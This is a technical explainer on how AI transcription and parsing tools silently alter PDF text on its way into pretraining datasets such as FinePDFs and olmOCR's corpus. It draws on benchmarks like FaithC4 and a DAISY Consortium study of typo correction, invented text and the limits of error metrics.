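# How AI models alter human-written documents on the way into pretraining data

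## How documents become training text

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a large language model. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens, and training adjusts its internal weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The training data must be plain text, a string of characters. Much human writing exists as web pages, PDF files or scans of paper, so developers first convert these sources to plain text, a process called ingestion.

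In many projects, another AI model does part of the conversion. It may transcribe a scanned page, describe a chart in words, or clean up text that an older tool extracted. It can correct, drop or invent words, and dataset builders usually still count the result as human text.

Open projects mostly publish their methods. *FinePDFs* (2025) describes how the AI company Hugging Face built a three-trillion-token dataset from PDFs. It names the tools used at each step and includes the prompts, and the company has released the code. *olmOCR* (2025) introduces a transcription tool from the research institute Ai2, which released the model weights, training data and code. So when researchers call the changes "silent", they usually mean that the changes are unlabeled, rather than secret. Anyone can look up which model processed an open corpus, but the data rarely has a field showing which sentences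 the model altered in each document.

### Why developers turned to PDFs

PDFs make up only about 0.6 percent of Common Crawl, the free web archive behind most open training data. They are worth the effort to process because they are long, dense documents such as reports, manuals, court filings and scientific papers. The median document in the FinePDFs dataset has about 5,300 characters, roughly twice as many as in comparable web datasets, and developers lack long documents for training models to handle long inputs.

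The other reason for using PDFs was supply. By the start of 2025, Hugging Face had effectively used up Common Crawl's ordinary web pages, and the remaining options seemed to be crawling the web itself or using synthetic data, meaning text whose words a model chose. PDFs were another source, a large stock of human writing that open projects had mostly ignored, although a model then transcribed a good part of it.

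In *Tagged PDF in the Wild*, Doubrov (2025) analyzed about 15 million PDFs from Common Crawl and classed roughly 12 percent as scans, files whose pages contain only images. Software can extract text from scans only by optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into characters.

### What a PDF stores

Even a PDF created in a word processor is awkward for software to read. Adobe developed the format in the 1990s to make a document look the same on every computer and printer, so a PDF contains instructions for drawing lines and placing glyphs (the drawn shapes of characters) on the page. It doesn't have to contain paragraphs, a reading order, or even letters.

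*Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF) and Some Challenges* (Allison, 2022) examines a one-page file containing the words "Hello World!" To draw the H, the file opens a run of text, sets a position and scale, selects a font, and draws the character code "!", which in that font is the code for the shape of an H. Extraction software depends on a separate lookup table to map the code back to the letter (hexadecimal 21 to hexadecimal 48). A page can look perfect without this table, as in Allison's example of a 2002 conference paper that is readable on screen but turns to nonsense when copied. The widely used extraction program pdftotext did no better. Tesseract, an open-source OCR program that works from the picture of the page, produced slightly noisy but usable text.

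After the software recovers the letters, it still has to put them in order. The runs of text have no logical connection to one another and can appear in the file in any sequence. Some programs that write PDFs store no space characters and instead move the drawing position to the right. An extractor then has to infer each space from the width of the letters, and may return "helloworld" or "H ello world". A two-column page can come out with each line in the left column joined to the line beside it in the right column, and footers can land in the middle of sentences. The text in a scanned PDF may itself be OCR output, which some scanners place invisibly over the image.

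Tags that mark headings, tables and reading order can make PDFs easier to extract. The PDF Association's *HuggingFace echoes SafeDocs* (2026) criticizes Hugging Face for calling extraction a "nightmare" without mentioning them. The objection has some force, since about half of the PDFs on the web carry tags by Doubrov's count. But only 44 percent of the tagged files fully follow ISO 32005, the standard for how tags may nest, or 63 percent if errors specific to the newest version of PDF are excluded. Even a well-formed tag can be wrong. In a sample of files whose tables looked suitable for checking, a layout model confirmed only 57 percent of the tagged tables. Some of the disagreement comes from the model's own errors, since people who reviewed 500 tables by hand found it right in 77 percent of cases. Tags would help with a sizeable minority of PDFs, but not with pages that are only images.

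### Three ways to get the text out

Pure parsing, the method that needs the least computation, reads the embedded text directly and infers structure from clues such as type size and the distance between fragments. In Hugging Face's timings, the fastest parser took about four milliseconds per page on an ordinary processor. A parser copies characters from the file, so it cannot replace a word with a likelier one. It makes the errors Allison catalogs and also mangles tables and formulas. It cannot extract text from a scan that has no text layer.

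A pipeline divides the job among several small models. One locates the blocks on the page, and software matches the embedded text to those blocks. Specialized extractors handle tables and figures, and a last step combines the results. Docling, a pipeline developed at IBM, took 2.5 seconds per page running only its layout model, and 1.4 seconds after Hugging Face compressed that model. Pipelines preserve structure better than pure parsing, although words are still broken into fragments and sometimes out of order. Errors at one stage also affect later ones. If the layout model cuts a table in two, the table extractor receives two halves and cannot detect the split. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) lists this propagation of errors and the loss of information between stages as the weaknesses of the design.

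The third method gives an image of the whole page to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text. Hugging Face judged this the best option for reading order, tables and mathematics, at about five pages per second on an H100, a data-center graphics processor. But it introduces a new kind of error. The model can invent names, tables or entire pages in ways that are hard to detect, as it did on some blank and picture-only pages in FinePDFs. It can also repeat a phrase until it reaches its output limit. *MDPBench* (2026) reports that the MonkeyOCR parser's developers attribute invented content partly to the long contexts that full pages produce.

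These categories have started to overlap. Some recent systems separate layout from reading, as a pipeline does, but use a VLM for the reading, so a system called a "pipeline" may still use a language model to produce the text. Neither design is clearly ahead. Pipeline methods held the top three places on OmniDocBench v1.6, a standard test of document parsing, until the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) reported a score of 96.58 for a single small model that reads the page in one pass.

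Cost, more than quality, determined how Hugging Face processed the PDFs for FinePDFs. It could not afford to run a VLM on 1.29 billion files, so it trained a classifier to send scans to a VLM called RolmOCR and everything else to Docling. About 369 million files, or 29 percent, went to the VLM, which is far more than the share of scans on the web. One reason, according to the dataset card, is that files Common Crawl had cut off for length, which Hugging Face downloaded again, always went to the VLM. But only 83 of the 232 such files in a sample the team labeled needed OCR. If the sample is representative, tens of millions of PDFs with readable embedded text went through a model that could rewrite them. The PDF Association complains that many AI systems always apply OCR and ignore the text already in the file.

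### Garbled errors and fluent errors

Older tools mostly make errors that are easy to spot. A missing lookup table produces strings of symbols, and a smudge turns an "e" into a "c". A program can detect these errors without comparing the text to the page. The method Allison describes identifies the language of the extracted text, then counts the words that are not among the 20,000 most common in that language. A high count suggests that OCR might extract the text better.

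Fluent errors pass this test, because every word is a real word in a plausible place. They also pass more modern ones. Hugging Face wrote a prompt that has a language model grade extraction quality from 0 to 3. Any garbage characters at all bring the grade down to 0, while clean, well-formatted text earns a 3. The grader receives only the extracted text, so a paragraph with no basis in the source page could earn full marks. (As it happens, filtering by this grade removed 64 percent of the data and barely changed the benchmark scores of small test models. Either garble does such models little harm or the benchmarks do not register it.)

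The best side-by-side evidence on the two kinds of error is in *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026). The team ran 13 VLMs and four traditional OCR systems on 175 page images from Uruguay's military dictatorship, mostly typewritten reports on badly degraded microfilm. The usual measure is word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct text. The best VLM had a median rate of 5 percent, against 22 percent for the best traditional system and 30 percent for Tesseract. However, the VLM's mean rate was 15 percent because it failed badly on a few pages.

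The researchers had told every model that accepted free instructions to preserve spelling, invent nothing and mark unreadable text as illegible. When they read the errors, they found that VLMs had still corrected some misspellings and left others alone. One model fixed "avejas" (for *abejas*, bees) but kept "permamentes" (for *permanentes*). Some added names to clearly legible lists of people, or replaced one country with another. Given a patch with no recoverable text, most models wrote plausible words that differed from model to model. This suggests that the words came from each model's language prior, the probabilities it assigns to words before taking the page into account. One system, Surya, tended to transcribe unclear Spanish words as English ones.

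Word error rate barely reflects these fluent errors. Replacing one surname with another on a 300-word page raises the rate by a third of a percentage point, as much as misreading "the" as "tbe". In an archive used to investigate human rights abuses, the wrong surname could put the wrong person in a file. Gardella and colleagues describe these errors with examples but do not count them, so their study establishes that VLMs make them, often on legible text, but not how many.

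Models can misread clear print as well as bad microfilm. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested the model DeepSeek-OCR on a clearly printed sentence in which some words had been replaced with absurd ones, and the model turned "Squeaker" into "Square" and "rebound" into "rebroadcast". Few real documents are that strange, but many contain typos, rare surnames and obsolete spellings, which are improbable in the same sense. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) measures what happens when a model replaces legible words because they are unlikely.

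### Four degrees of involvement

So far, the model's task has been to copy text. Developers also use models for larger tasks, which are named separately below and ordered by what happens to the author's own words.

In transcription, the model writes out the words on the page. In description, it writes new sentences about non-text content, such as a chart or photograph, and adds them beside the author's words. In normalization, it rewrites extracted text into a cleaner or more uniform form, for example by correcting spelling or standardizing notation. Rephrasing changes the text most, because the model restates the document in new words to make more training text.

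This example uses an invented page from a ferry company's newsletter. The page has one sentence with a typo, a small table without headings, and a bar chart titled "Late sailings". The chart's axis is marked 0, 5 and 10, and its three bars have no number labels. The June bar is the tallest. Each row below starts from the original page.

| Degree | Sentence | Table | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | The ferry recieved 412 passengers in June. | May 530, June 412, July 655 | Late sailings 0 5 10 May June July |
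| Description | As above | As above | A bar chart shows late sailings peaking at about nine in June. |
| Normalization | The ferry received 412 passengers in June. | Passengers by month: May 530, June 412, July 655 | Late sailings, May to July |
| Rephrasing | Ferry traffic dipped to 412 passengers in June as delays mounted, then recovered to 655 in July. | Merged into the sentence | Merged into the sentence |

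Transcription keeps the typo and reduces the chart to fragments of text. Hugging Face found so many such fragments in its Docling output that it discarded any picture text in which letters made up 80 percent or less of the characters. That rule would have removed the ferry chart's text, in which 23 of the 34 characters are letters. Description keeps the chart understandable, but it adds the phrase "about nine", which nobody at the ferry company wrote. The model estimated that number from the height of a bar and may be wrong.

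Normalization seems harmless here, and "received" is probably the better text for most training purposes, though a historian of spelling would want the original "recieved". The added heading is a small, safe inference. The rephrased version keeps every number correct but adds "as delays mounted", which hints at a cause that isn't in the newsletter.

The boundaries between the table's categories are less firm than they look. If a developer asks for a transcription and the model changes a misspelling to "received", that is a rewriting error, because the model wrote the expected word instead of the one shown. But the output is identical to a successful normalization. No one can tell from the text alone which of the two happened, or whether the company had spelled the word correctly in the first place.

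There is a strong case for treating a faithful transcription as the author's text and a weak case for treating a rephrased document that way, but the cases in between are hard to classify as human or synthetic. The classification matters in practice because developers treat the two kinds of text differently, partly out of worry about model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when successive generations of models train on earlier models' output. Classifying a document requires a record of what the model did to it. The dataset card from Hugging Face shows what one of the better-documented corpora currently records. Each document has an "extractor" field, which reads either "docling" or "rolmOCR", and in November 2025 the company had to correct a misalignment between the two. The field holds one value for the whole document, even if the document runs to hundreds of pages. A user can learn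 from it that a VLM read the ferry newsletter, but not whether "received" was the original spelling or the model's.

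## FaithC4: do vision-language models copy a page or correct it?

A model that writes "received" for "recieved" had the right letters in front of it. It may still write different ones because it draws on two things: how well a candidate text fits the image, and how likely that text was before the model looked. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with expectation, relates them:

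P(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P(text)

The left side is the probability of a text given the image, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(image | text) is the probability that a page with this text would look like this image. P(text) is the language prior.

In this example with invented numbers, a model is transcribing the phrase "a serious prbolem". It gives "problem" a 1 in 100 chance of coming next and "prbolem" a 1 in 10 million chance, so the prior favors the correct spelling by 100,000 to 1. If the model reads the letters clearly, the image might favor "prbolem" by a million to 1. The misspelling is then 10 times as likely as the correct spelling, and the model copies it. If the model reads the letters less clearly, the image might favor "prbolem" by only 1,000 to 1. The correct spelling is then 100 times as likely, and the model writes "problem" even though the image still favors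 the misspelling.

Programmers built spelling correctors on this formula around 1990. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through the typed phrase "two of thew". "Thew" is a real word for muscular strength, and judged by the letters alone, it is more than 100,000 times as likely as "the". But "the" is so much more common after "two of" that it comes out about 35 times as likely overall. Kolak, Byrne and Resnik (2003) applied the same idea to OCR in *A Generative Probabilistic OCR Model for NLP Applications*. They ran an English OCR program on a French Bible, corrected its output with the formula, and cut the word error rate from 18.3 to 6.8 percent.

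The aim in both cases was correction, whereas a transcription should keep any typo on the page. Jurafsky and Martin warn that even in spelling correction, the basic method replaces correct but rare words, such as names, with more frequent ones. More careful systems change a word only if the alternative is more likely by a set margin.

A VLM learns P(text | image) directly from examples, with no separate component for each factor. The formula describes the two influences on that probability, not how the model computes it. Still, weaker vision should lead to more guessing, and results from DeepSeek-OCR fit that prediction. Its modes differ in how many visual tokens (the units that carry image information) they use to represent a page. When *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* replaced whole pages of text with random letters, precision fell from 98 to 62 percent in a mode with many visual tokens,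 and from 88 to 20 percent in the most compressed mode. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system, lost about 5 points. When the text was less badly damaged, DeepSeek-OCR acted as a spelling corrector, changing "ayreadl" to "already".

### Planted typos

A tester has to know exactly what was on a page to tell whether a model copied or corrected it. In July 2026 five researchers at Amazon released FaithC4, a benchmark in which they planted the errors themselves. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* describes how they rendered passages from C4, a large collection of web text, as 1,455 single-page documents in small, clean type, with 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean.

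FaithC4 includes altered versions of each page, made in up to three ways. Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word ("standard" becomes "sdanartd"), random substitution replaces every letter in a word ("xkpmewqi"), and visual substitution swaps letters for look-alikes ("stsndord"). Chinese pages have no scrambled version because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. Each alteration changes about 5 percent of a page's characters. On an English page of 599 words, scrambling affects about 44 words. The altered text is treated as the correct answer, so restoring "standard" counts as an error.

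The team tested eight general-purpose VLMs, five VLMs specialized for OCR, and two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR. They asked the general models to extract all the text and didn't mention typos. On clean English pages, almost every system was close to perfect, with word error rates from 0.14 to 3.04 percent.

In English, the planted typos raised the traditional programs' error rates by at most 0.72 percentage points. Error rates rose by 0.1 to 3.4 points for the OCR-specialized VLMs, depending on the model and the alteration, and by 0.6 to 3.4 points for most general-purpose VLMs. The largest increase was 6.9 points, for the general-purpose model InternVL3.5-4B. Google's Gemini-3-Flash was as steady as the traditional programs, with an increase of at most 0.23 points.

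The researchers attribute this ordering to the strength of each model's language prior, but they did not measure that strength. Gemini-3-Flash presumably has a strong prior too, and it may just recognize the letters better. A test on clean text would not have shown the difference, because Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, both misread 0.35 percent of the words on clean English pages.

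A model might transcribe altered text less accurately because strange strings are hard to write, not because it is correcting them. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility about their own results in Ancient Greek and Arabic in *Reading or Guessing?*. When they altered letters on rendered pages, the character error rates of five VLMs, including Ai2's olmOCR-2, rose by 11 to 42 points, compared with 3 to 6 for two traditional systems. Reordering whole words made little difference, so the increase came from changes within words.

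FaithC4 gives some reason to prefer the correction explanation. Random strings are the strangest of the three alterations, yet all 13 VLMs misread a smaller share of them than of scrambled English words. The two traditional programs did about equally well on both. This is what the formula predicts, since "sdanartd" resembles a likely word and "xkpmewqi" doesn't. (Pages with random strings also have fewer altered words, which may explain part of the gap.)

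The paper reports the same ordering of the three classes in Chinese and Korean, but its figures don't fully match that ordering. In Chinese, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B got no worse under either alteration, while Tesseract ranked in the middle. In Korean, Tesseract's error rate rose more than any other system's under random substitution, but it had already misread 40 percent of the words on clean pages, so this result is weak evidence about traditional OCR as a class. The figures do support the narrower claim that many VLMs transcribe altered text less faithfully in all three languages.

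### How often a model restores the original word

A model is most clearly correcting the page when it outputs the original word instead of the altered one. The researchers sorted errors on scrambled English words into four groups: restorations of the original, near misses within two edits of the printed string, looser resemblances, and unrelated words. Restorations made up 58.6 percent of olmOCR-2's errors, the highest share of any system, and none of the errors by Tesseract, docTR or Gemini-3-Flash.

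The paper's prose wrongly describes these figures as shares of all altered words, which would mean that olmOCR-2 corrects most typos. The four groups add up to 100 percent, but none of them includes words the model copied correctly. And if olmOCR-2 had restored 58.6 percent of the scrambled words, those words alone would have raised its error rate by more than 4 points, but the total rise was 3.4 points.

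olmOCR-2 misread 4.8 percent of scrambled words, and 58.6 percent of those misreadings restored the original word, so it restored 2.8 percent of all scrambled words. With 44 scrambled words on a page, it restored about one and copied about 42 as printed. The fourth column below gives the same rate for other systems.

| System | Scrambled words misread | Share of those errors that restore the original | Scrambled words restored | Error rate on unaltered words: clean page → scrambled page |
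|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.40% → 0.57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (general) | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.35% → 0.41% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro (OCR) | 1.2% | 16% | 0.2% | 0.37% → 0.93% |
| LightOnOCR-2 (OCR) | 2.0% | 54% | 1.1% | 0.36% → 1.66% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (general) | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% | 0.35% → 2.18% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (general) | 4.0% | 31% | 1.2% | 0.40% → 2.93% |
| olmOCR-2 (OCR) | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% | 0.42% → 3.76% |
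| InternVL3.5-4B (general) | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% | 1.34% → 7.89% |

The last column shows a larger effect. Scrambling some words made the models misread unchanged words too. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the error rate on unchanged words rose to 7.3 times its clean-page level. This is the paper's headline figure, but it covers only general-purpose VLMs, and olmOCR-2's ratio is about 9.

On a 599-word page, this means olmOCR-2 made about 21 errors on untouched words and 2 on scrambled ones. Roughly nine in ten of its extra errors fell on correctly spelled words. It probably got most of these words slightly wrong rather than leaving them out, because its character-level score fell by only about 1.5 points, or some 50 characters for 20 extra wrong words. Skipped passages would have lowered the score more.

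The researchers suggest that restoration and spread share a cause, since models that do more of one tend to do more of the other. The table shows that this correlation is loose. Another possibility is that a few odd strings in a VLM's output upset its later predictions, because it picks each word partly from what it has already written. Whatever the cause, a page full of codes, archaic spellings or foreign names may also come out with errors in its ordinary words.

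An earlier version of *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* ran a similar test on 1,706 English documents from arXiv and GitHub. Scores for matching words fell by up to 14 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and by less than 1 for Tesseract. Tesseract also serves as a control for the alteration that swapped look-alike letters, where about 15 percent of its errors matched the original word. It restored none of the scrambled words in FaithC4, so these matches were probably misreadings that happened to undo the swap. Some of the VLMs' apparent corrections of look-alike letters must be the same. Scrambling is a cleaner test because misreading a letter or two won't put the others back in order.

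The two versions give different results for individual models. Scrambling barely affected PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 in the earlier test, but raised its word error rate by 3.2 points in FaithC4. The documents, prompts and scoring all differed, so a single result is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Looking inside the model

The Amazon team also examined the internal states of Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes its input through 36 successive layers. They highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked the model to name it, first on the clean page and then on each altered version. At intervals through the layers, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal states on the clean and altered pages. Cosine similarity is 1 when two states point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

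The states were almost identical up to layer 12, then diverged. By the last layer, similarity had fallen to 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alikes and 0.32 for random strings. The model restored 4.9 percent of scrambled words, 6 percent of look-alikes and no random strings. Of the 20 scrambled words it restored, 19 were in the quarter whose internal state had moved least. The paper gives the rate for that quarter as 4.66 percent, but this is 19 out of all 409 scrambled words. The quarter contains about 102 words, so its rate is close to 19 percent.

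The researchers conclude from this that rewriting depends on how far the typo moves the model's internal state, but the evidence is close to circular. They measured the state just before the model began its answer, and the last layer's state at that point determines the first piece of text the model writes. If the model is about to write "problem" for both the clean and the altered page, the two states will be similar for that reason alone. Similarity at the last layer may be a sign that the model is already set to write the original word, without explaining why.

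FaithC4 also found that the model paid more attention to a scrambled word than to the clean version, about twice as much in some layers, and inferred that the model detects the typo and corrects it anyway. But the attention figure is an average over all the scrambled words, and the model left 95 percent of them uncorrected. Attention was lowest in the quarter of the words that contained nearly all the corrections.

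Word length mattered too. The model restored 8 to 10 percent of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3 percent of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. With so few long words, their true rate could well be 1 or 2 percent, so the cutoff may be less sharp than the paper says. Scrambling also moves most of the letters in a long word, whereas a typist usually gets one or two wrong, so the model may correct ordinary typos in long words more often than this result suggests.

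Taking the image away measures the language prior more directly. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the probability of each piece of a model's output with and without the image. When olmOCR-2 read Greek, its whole-word substitutions depended less on the image than its confusions between similar letters did, as the language-prior explanation predicts. For Qwen3-VL-8B, whole-word errors depended on the image more than letter confusions did, so the same kind of mistake can have different causes in different models.

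### Ordinary typos in a 317-page report

Unlike most documents, FaithC4's pages have no scanning noise, and about one word in 14 is jumbled on the scrambled pages. Real typos are rarer and usually closer to the intended word, which could make a model more likely to fix each one.

The team's own check on 150 real documents doesn't settle this. The task was to find Amazon product codes, which are ten-character strings with no familiar spelling to revert to. Systems that transcribed the page and passed the text to a second, larger model did much better than VLMs that answered directly from the image. But those VLMs were all small, and they had to find the codes as well as read them.

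The DAISY Consortium, an international group that works on accessible publishing, provides better evidence on ordinary text. Its study *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compares nine tools on one document, the 317-page final report of the Canadian commission on the 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia. Each run covered about 70,000 words of comparable prose. The title counts the words from all runs together, and the testers ran the less predictable tools at least five times each.

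The testers first compared the output of Gemini Flash 3.5, their main model, with the PDF's embedded text, and about one word in 30 differed. Nearly all of the differences were faults in the embedded text, such as "COvID" for "COVID" and words broken by line-end hyphens, where Gemini had read the page correctly. Checking by eye against the printed page, the testers found four real changes. Gemini had corrected "theme" to "them" and "came" to "come", respelled a Mi'kmaq proper noun, and changed the surname "Mae" to "Mac".

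| Tool | Runs | Changes confirmed against the page |
|---|---|---|
| ABBYY FineReader 14 (traditional OCR) | 1 per language setting | 7 errors in accented letters, or 1 with French switched on; no rewording |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, original prompt | 1 | 4 |
| Marker | 7 | The same 7 rewrites every time, plus misread characters in some runs |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 5 | 8 to 12 per run, including 5 to 8 rewordings |
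| Mistral OCR | 5 | "Portapique" to "Portuguese" 3 to 5 times per run, plus a few repeated changes |
| Equalify Reflow | 5 | "theme" to "them" and about 260 altered quotation marks every time, plus up to 3 paraphrases that varied |

Rewriting was rare overall, with Gemini changing one word in 17,500 and Marker one in 10,000. But the tools may have corrected a large share of the typos, since Gemini, Marker, Mistral OCR and Equalify Reflow all corrected "theme". The exact share is unknown, because a typo that every tool copied would not have shown up as a difference. FaithC4's figure of about 3 percent for olmOCR-2 could therefore be too low for everyday mistakes. Neither study tested RolmOCR, the model used to transcribe the scans for FinePDFs.

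The rare words fared worst, as Jurafsky and Martin's warning about names would suggest. Marker turned "denturist" (a maker of dentures) into "dentist" and "Michaella" into "Michaela" in all seven runs. Both original words are longer than the eight-letter cutoff in the Amazon probe. Mistral OCR changed "Portapique", the community where the shooting began, to "Portuguese". In a training corpus, errors like these would remove facts that few other documents repeat.

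Running a tool twice and comparing the results would catch some of the changes. Equalify Reflow, which has the language model Claude edit text extracted by Docling, wrote "hearing" for "reading" in one run and "Highway 2" for "Highway 4" in another. Marker made the same rewrites every time, so comparing runs would not reveal them.

These changes are easy to miss. The DAISY Consortium's *PDF Conversions Put to the Test* (2026), a companion benchmark, lists PaddleOCR among the tools that have no language model and never reworded anything. The full article corrects both points. The version tested uses a language model to produce its text, and it changed "disserved" to "dissolved".

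ABBYY was the most literal of the tools that read the page image, but literal copying is only part of what developers want. The companion benchmark compares seven tools, not including ABBYY, on 12 criteria such as reading order, headings, tables and equations. Marker, Claude and Gemini each scored 92 percent. MuPDF, which extracts embedded text and changes nothing, scored 25 percent, partly because it can't read scans.

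### Telling the model not to correct

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to copy exactly. The DAISY testers noticed that their original prompt described the formatting in detail but never told Gemini to copy word for word. They added a rule to transcribe every character as written and leave spelling, grammar and names alone, even when clearly wrong. Over five runs with the new prompt, Gemini made between zero and two changes per run, down from four in the single run with the old prompt. It also transcribed the surname "Mae" correctly.

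DAISY concludes that the new prompt made Gemini safe on names and meaning. That slightly overstates the result, since Gemini still respelled two Mi'kmaq proper nouns. Its remaining changes also differed from run to run, so nobody could list them in advance and fix them afterwards.

The Amazon team tested a similar instruction on two small models, telling them that the document might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters and that they should not correct anything. In the formula, this warning raises P(text) for misspelled words. With the warning, the rise in error rate caused by deliberately scrambled text fell from 2.04 to 1.07 points for Qwen3-VL-4B (48 percent) and from 1.48 to 1.04 points for Qwen3.5-4B (30 percent).

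The size of that benefit is uncertain. In the main experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B's rise with the ordinary prompt was 3.31 points, much higher than in this one, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. That difference is larger than the improvement from the new prompt.

The warning may also increase errors on clean pages. With it, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on those pages more than doubled, from 0.29 to 0.66 percent, which would matter for a corpus in which most pages have few typos. But the increase could be a fluke, because the rate returned to 0.29 percent when the researchers kept the warning and switched on the model's "thinking" mode, in which a model can reason before it answers. Neither model wrote any reasoning in that mode, and it brought no consistent further gain on the altered pages.

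Weaker instructions are less effective. The prompt in the earlier Amazon test told models to add nothing that wasn't in the document, yet Qwen3-VL-4B still lost 14 points. Larger models don't solve the problem either. Within the two Qwen families, larger models generally read clean pages better, but the 2-billion-parameter models lost the least accuracy to typos. The only smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, and all the larger ones, up to 30 billion, lost more.

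Developers can also intervene while the model is generating text. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried two methods, M3ID and VCD, that adjust the output to rely more on the image and less on which text is likely. M3ID reduced errors in Greek for two Qwen models but increased them in Arabic. VCD helped the same models in Arabic but made no significant difference in Greek. A developer would have to test such a method on every model used and every script in the corpus, using pages whose correct text is already known.

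## olmOCR: a trillion tokens of PDF text transcribed for Olmo 3

olmOCR-2, one of the models tested on FaithC4, is the second version of a tool that Ai2 built to turn PDFs into training data. The first version transcribed about 100 million PDFs for Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that Ai2 released in late 2025. Its output makes up roughly one in seven tokens of their main pretraining mix. Because Ai2 also published the prompts and the corpus, anyone can follow a page from PDF to training text and see where a model had the chance to change it.

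### From a page image to text

olmOCR handles one page at a time. It draws the page as an image, 1,024 pixels along the longer side in version 1, and passes it to a VLM with 7 billion parameters. The VLM writes out the page in reading order, puts equations into LaTeX (a typesetting code for mathematics), and leaves out running headers and footers. Even a perfect result is therefore not a literal copy, since the developers want some of the page's text gone.

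In version 1, the VLM also receives some of the text stored in the PDF. Poznanski, Rangapur and colleagues call this document anchoring in *Unlocking Trillions of Tokens in PDFs with Vision Language Models*. The open-source library pypdf extracts blocks of embedded text and their positions. The blocks are often out of order, so the VLM can't just copy them. The software samples blocks, favoring those at the start and end of the document, until the prompt reaches the 6,000-character limit. In a typical prompt, the image takes up about 1,000 tokens and the embedded text about 1,800.

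The embedded text gives the model a second piece of evidence about the text on the page. If "prbolem" appears in both the image and the embedded text, the model should be more likely to copy the misspelling. A scan has either no embedded text or the output of an older OCR program, including its errors.

### GPT-4o as the source of correct answers

To train the VLM, Ai2 needed a large set of pages paired with correct text. The team judged human transcription too expensive and existing extraction tools too unreliable, so it used OpenAI's GPT-4o to transcribe 258,641 pages from 102,825 English documents, at most three pages from each. Web PDFs supplied 93 percent of the pages, and scanned public-domain books supplied the rest. A little over half of the material was academic.

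The team had also tried Google's Gemini, but dropped it because Google's service flagged much of the output as too close to Gemini's training data. Even accurate transcriptions could be flagged, since a correct copy of a public document should match any other copy. The flags suggest that Gemini had been trained on many of these documents. GPT-4o may have been trained on them too, and a model that has partly memorized a document could fill in a hard-to-read passage with memorized text, and no flag would reveal it.

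GPT-4o on its own was not faithful enough. Poznanski and colleagues found that it tended to omit, rewrite or complete content on dense pages and complex layouts. Given only the image, it often finished sentences that a page break had cut off, and invented longer passages where the image was ambiguous. For example, one page might end with "The board voted to" and the next begin with "postpone the sale." A model that completes the sentence might write "The board voted to approve the budget." The transcript would then contain a decision the board never made, followed by a fragment of the real one.

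GPT-4o also captioned pictures without being asked to. To address this, the team used an output format that made GPT-4o fill in fields for the page's language, its orientation and whether it contained a table before the field for the text. The model could leave the text field empty, for example when a page contained only a photograph.

Anchoring seemed to the team to reduce invented text, but their measurements barely show it. On olmOCR-Bench, Ai2's own test of PDF transcription, anchoring raised GPT-4o's score from 68.9 to 69.9 percent, which is within the margin of error, and most of that gain came from pages of dense small print. Gemini Flash 2 improved more, from 57.8 to 63.8 percent. These scores don't contradict the team's observation, because the benchmark rarely detects invented text.

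Newer versions of olmOCR don't use this anchor text, according to Ai2's documentation. RolmOCR, which was used for FinePDFs, also omits it, and its maker, Reducto, calls the omission a tradeoff. The FaithC4 results for olmOCR-2 therefore describe a model that was given only the page image.

Ai2 then trained Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM from Alibaba, to reproduce GPT-4o's output, including any errors. Training ran for 10,000 steps, or about 1.2 passes through the pages, and took 16 hours on a machine with eight H100s. If GPT-4o had changed "recieved" to "received" on a training page, training pushed the smaller model toward making the same change.

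Cost was the reason for training a smaller model. Poznanski and colleagues put the cost of olmOCR at $178 per million pages on an H100, against $6,240 for GPT-4o at OpenAI's discounted batch price. At 1,000 tokens per page, transcribing the Olmo 3 PDF collection would cost about $170,000 with olmOCR and $6 million with GPT-4o. In *The OLMOCR Project*, Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini (2026) give a price of $165 per 10,000 pages, but this must be a mistake for $165 per million pages. They timed 10,000 pages at 36 minutes 47 seconds on a GPU that rents for $2.69 an hour, which comes to $1.65.

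### Agreement with GPT-4o

The team measured how well the trained model imitates GPT-4o by aligning the two models' transcripts of the same page and counting the share of words that match. The average score was 0.875. When GPT-4o transcribed the pages a second time, its two versions matched at 0.954, so even a very good imitator would be unlikely to score much above 0.954.

These scores measure imitation rather than accuracy, because they compare the smaller model's transcripts with GPT-4o's instead of with the page. If the page has "recieved" and both models write "received", the word counts as a match. If GPT-4o corrects the typo and the smaller model keeps it, the smaller model's score drops even though its copy is faithful. Two transcripts can also differ without either having a wrong word, for example over whether to keep a footer or where to put a caption. A later release of olmOCR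 beat GPT-4o on Ai2's benchmark, 75.5 to 69.9, which suggests that not every departure from GPT-4o is a mistake.

The 0.954 score suggests that some of the labels contain errors, because two GPT-4o runs differed on about one word in 22. Many of these differences may be harmless, but wherever the runs spell the same printed word differently, at least one of them is wrong.

### Loops and retries

The most common failure was endless repetition of a word, line or paragraph. Software can detect this easily, because the output never ends properly or doesn't fit the required format. olmOCR then retries the page, and uses pdftotext if the page keeps failing.

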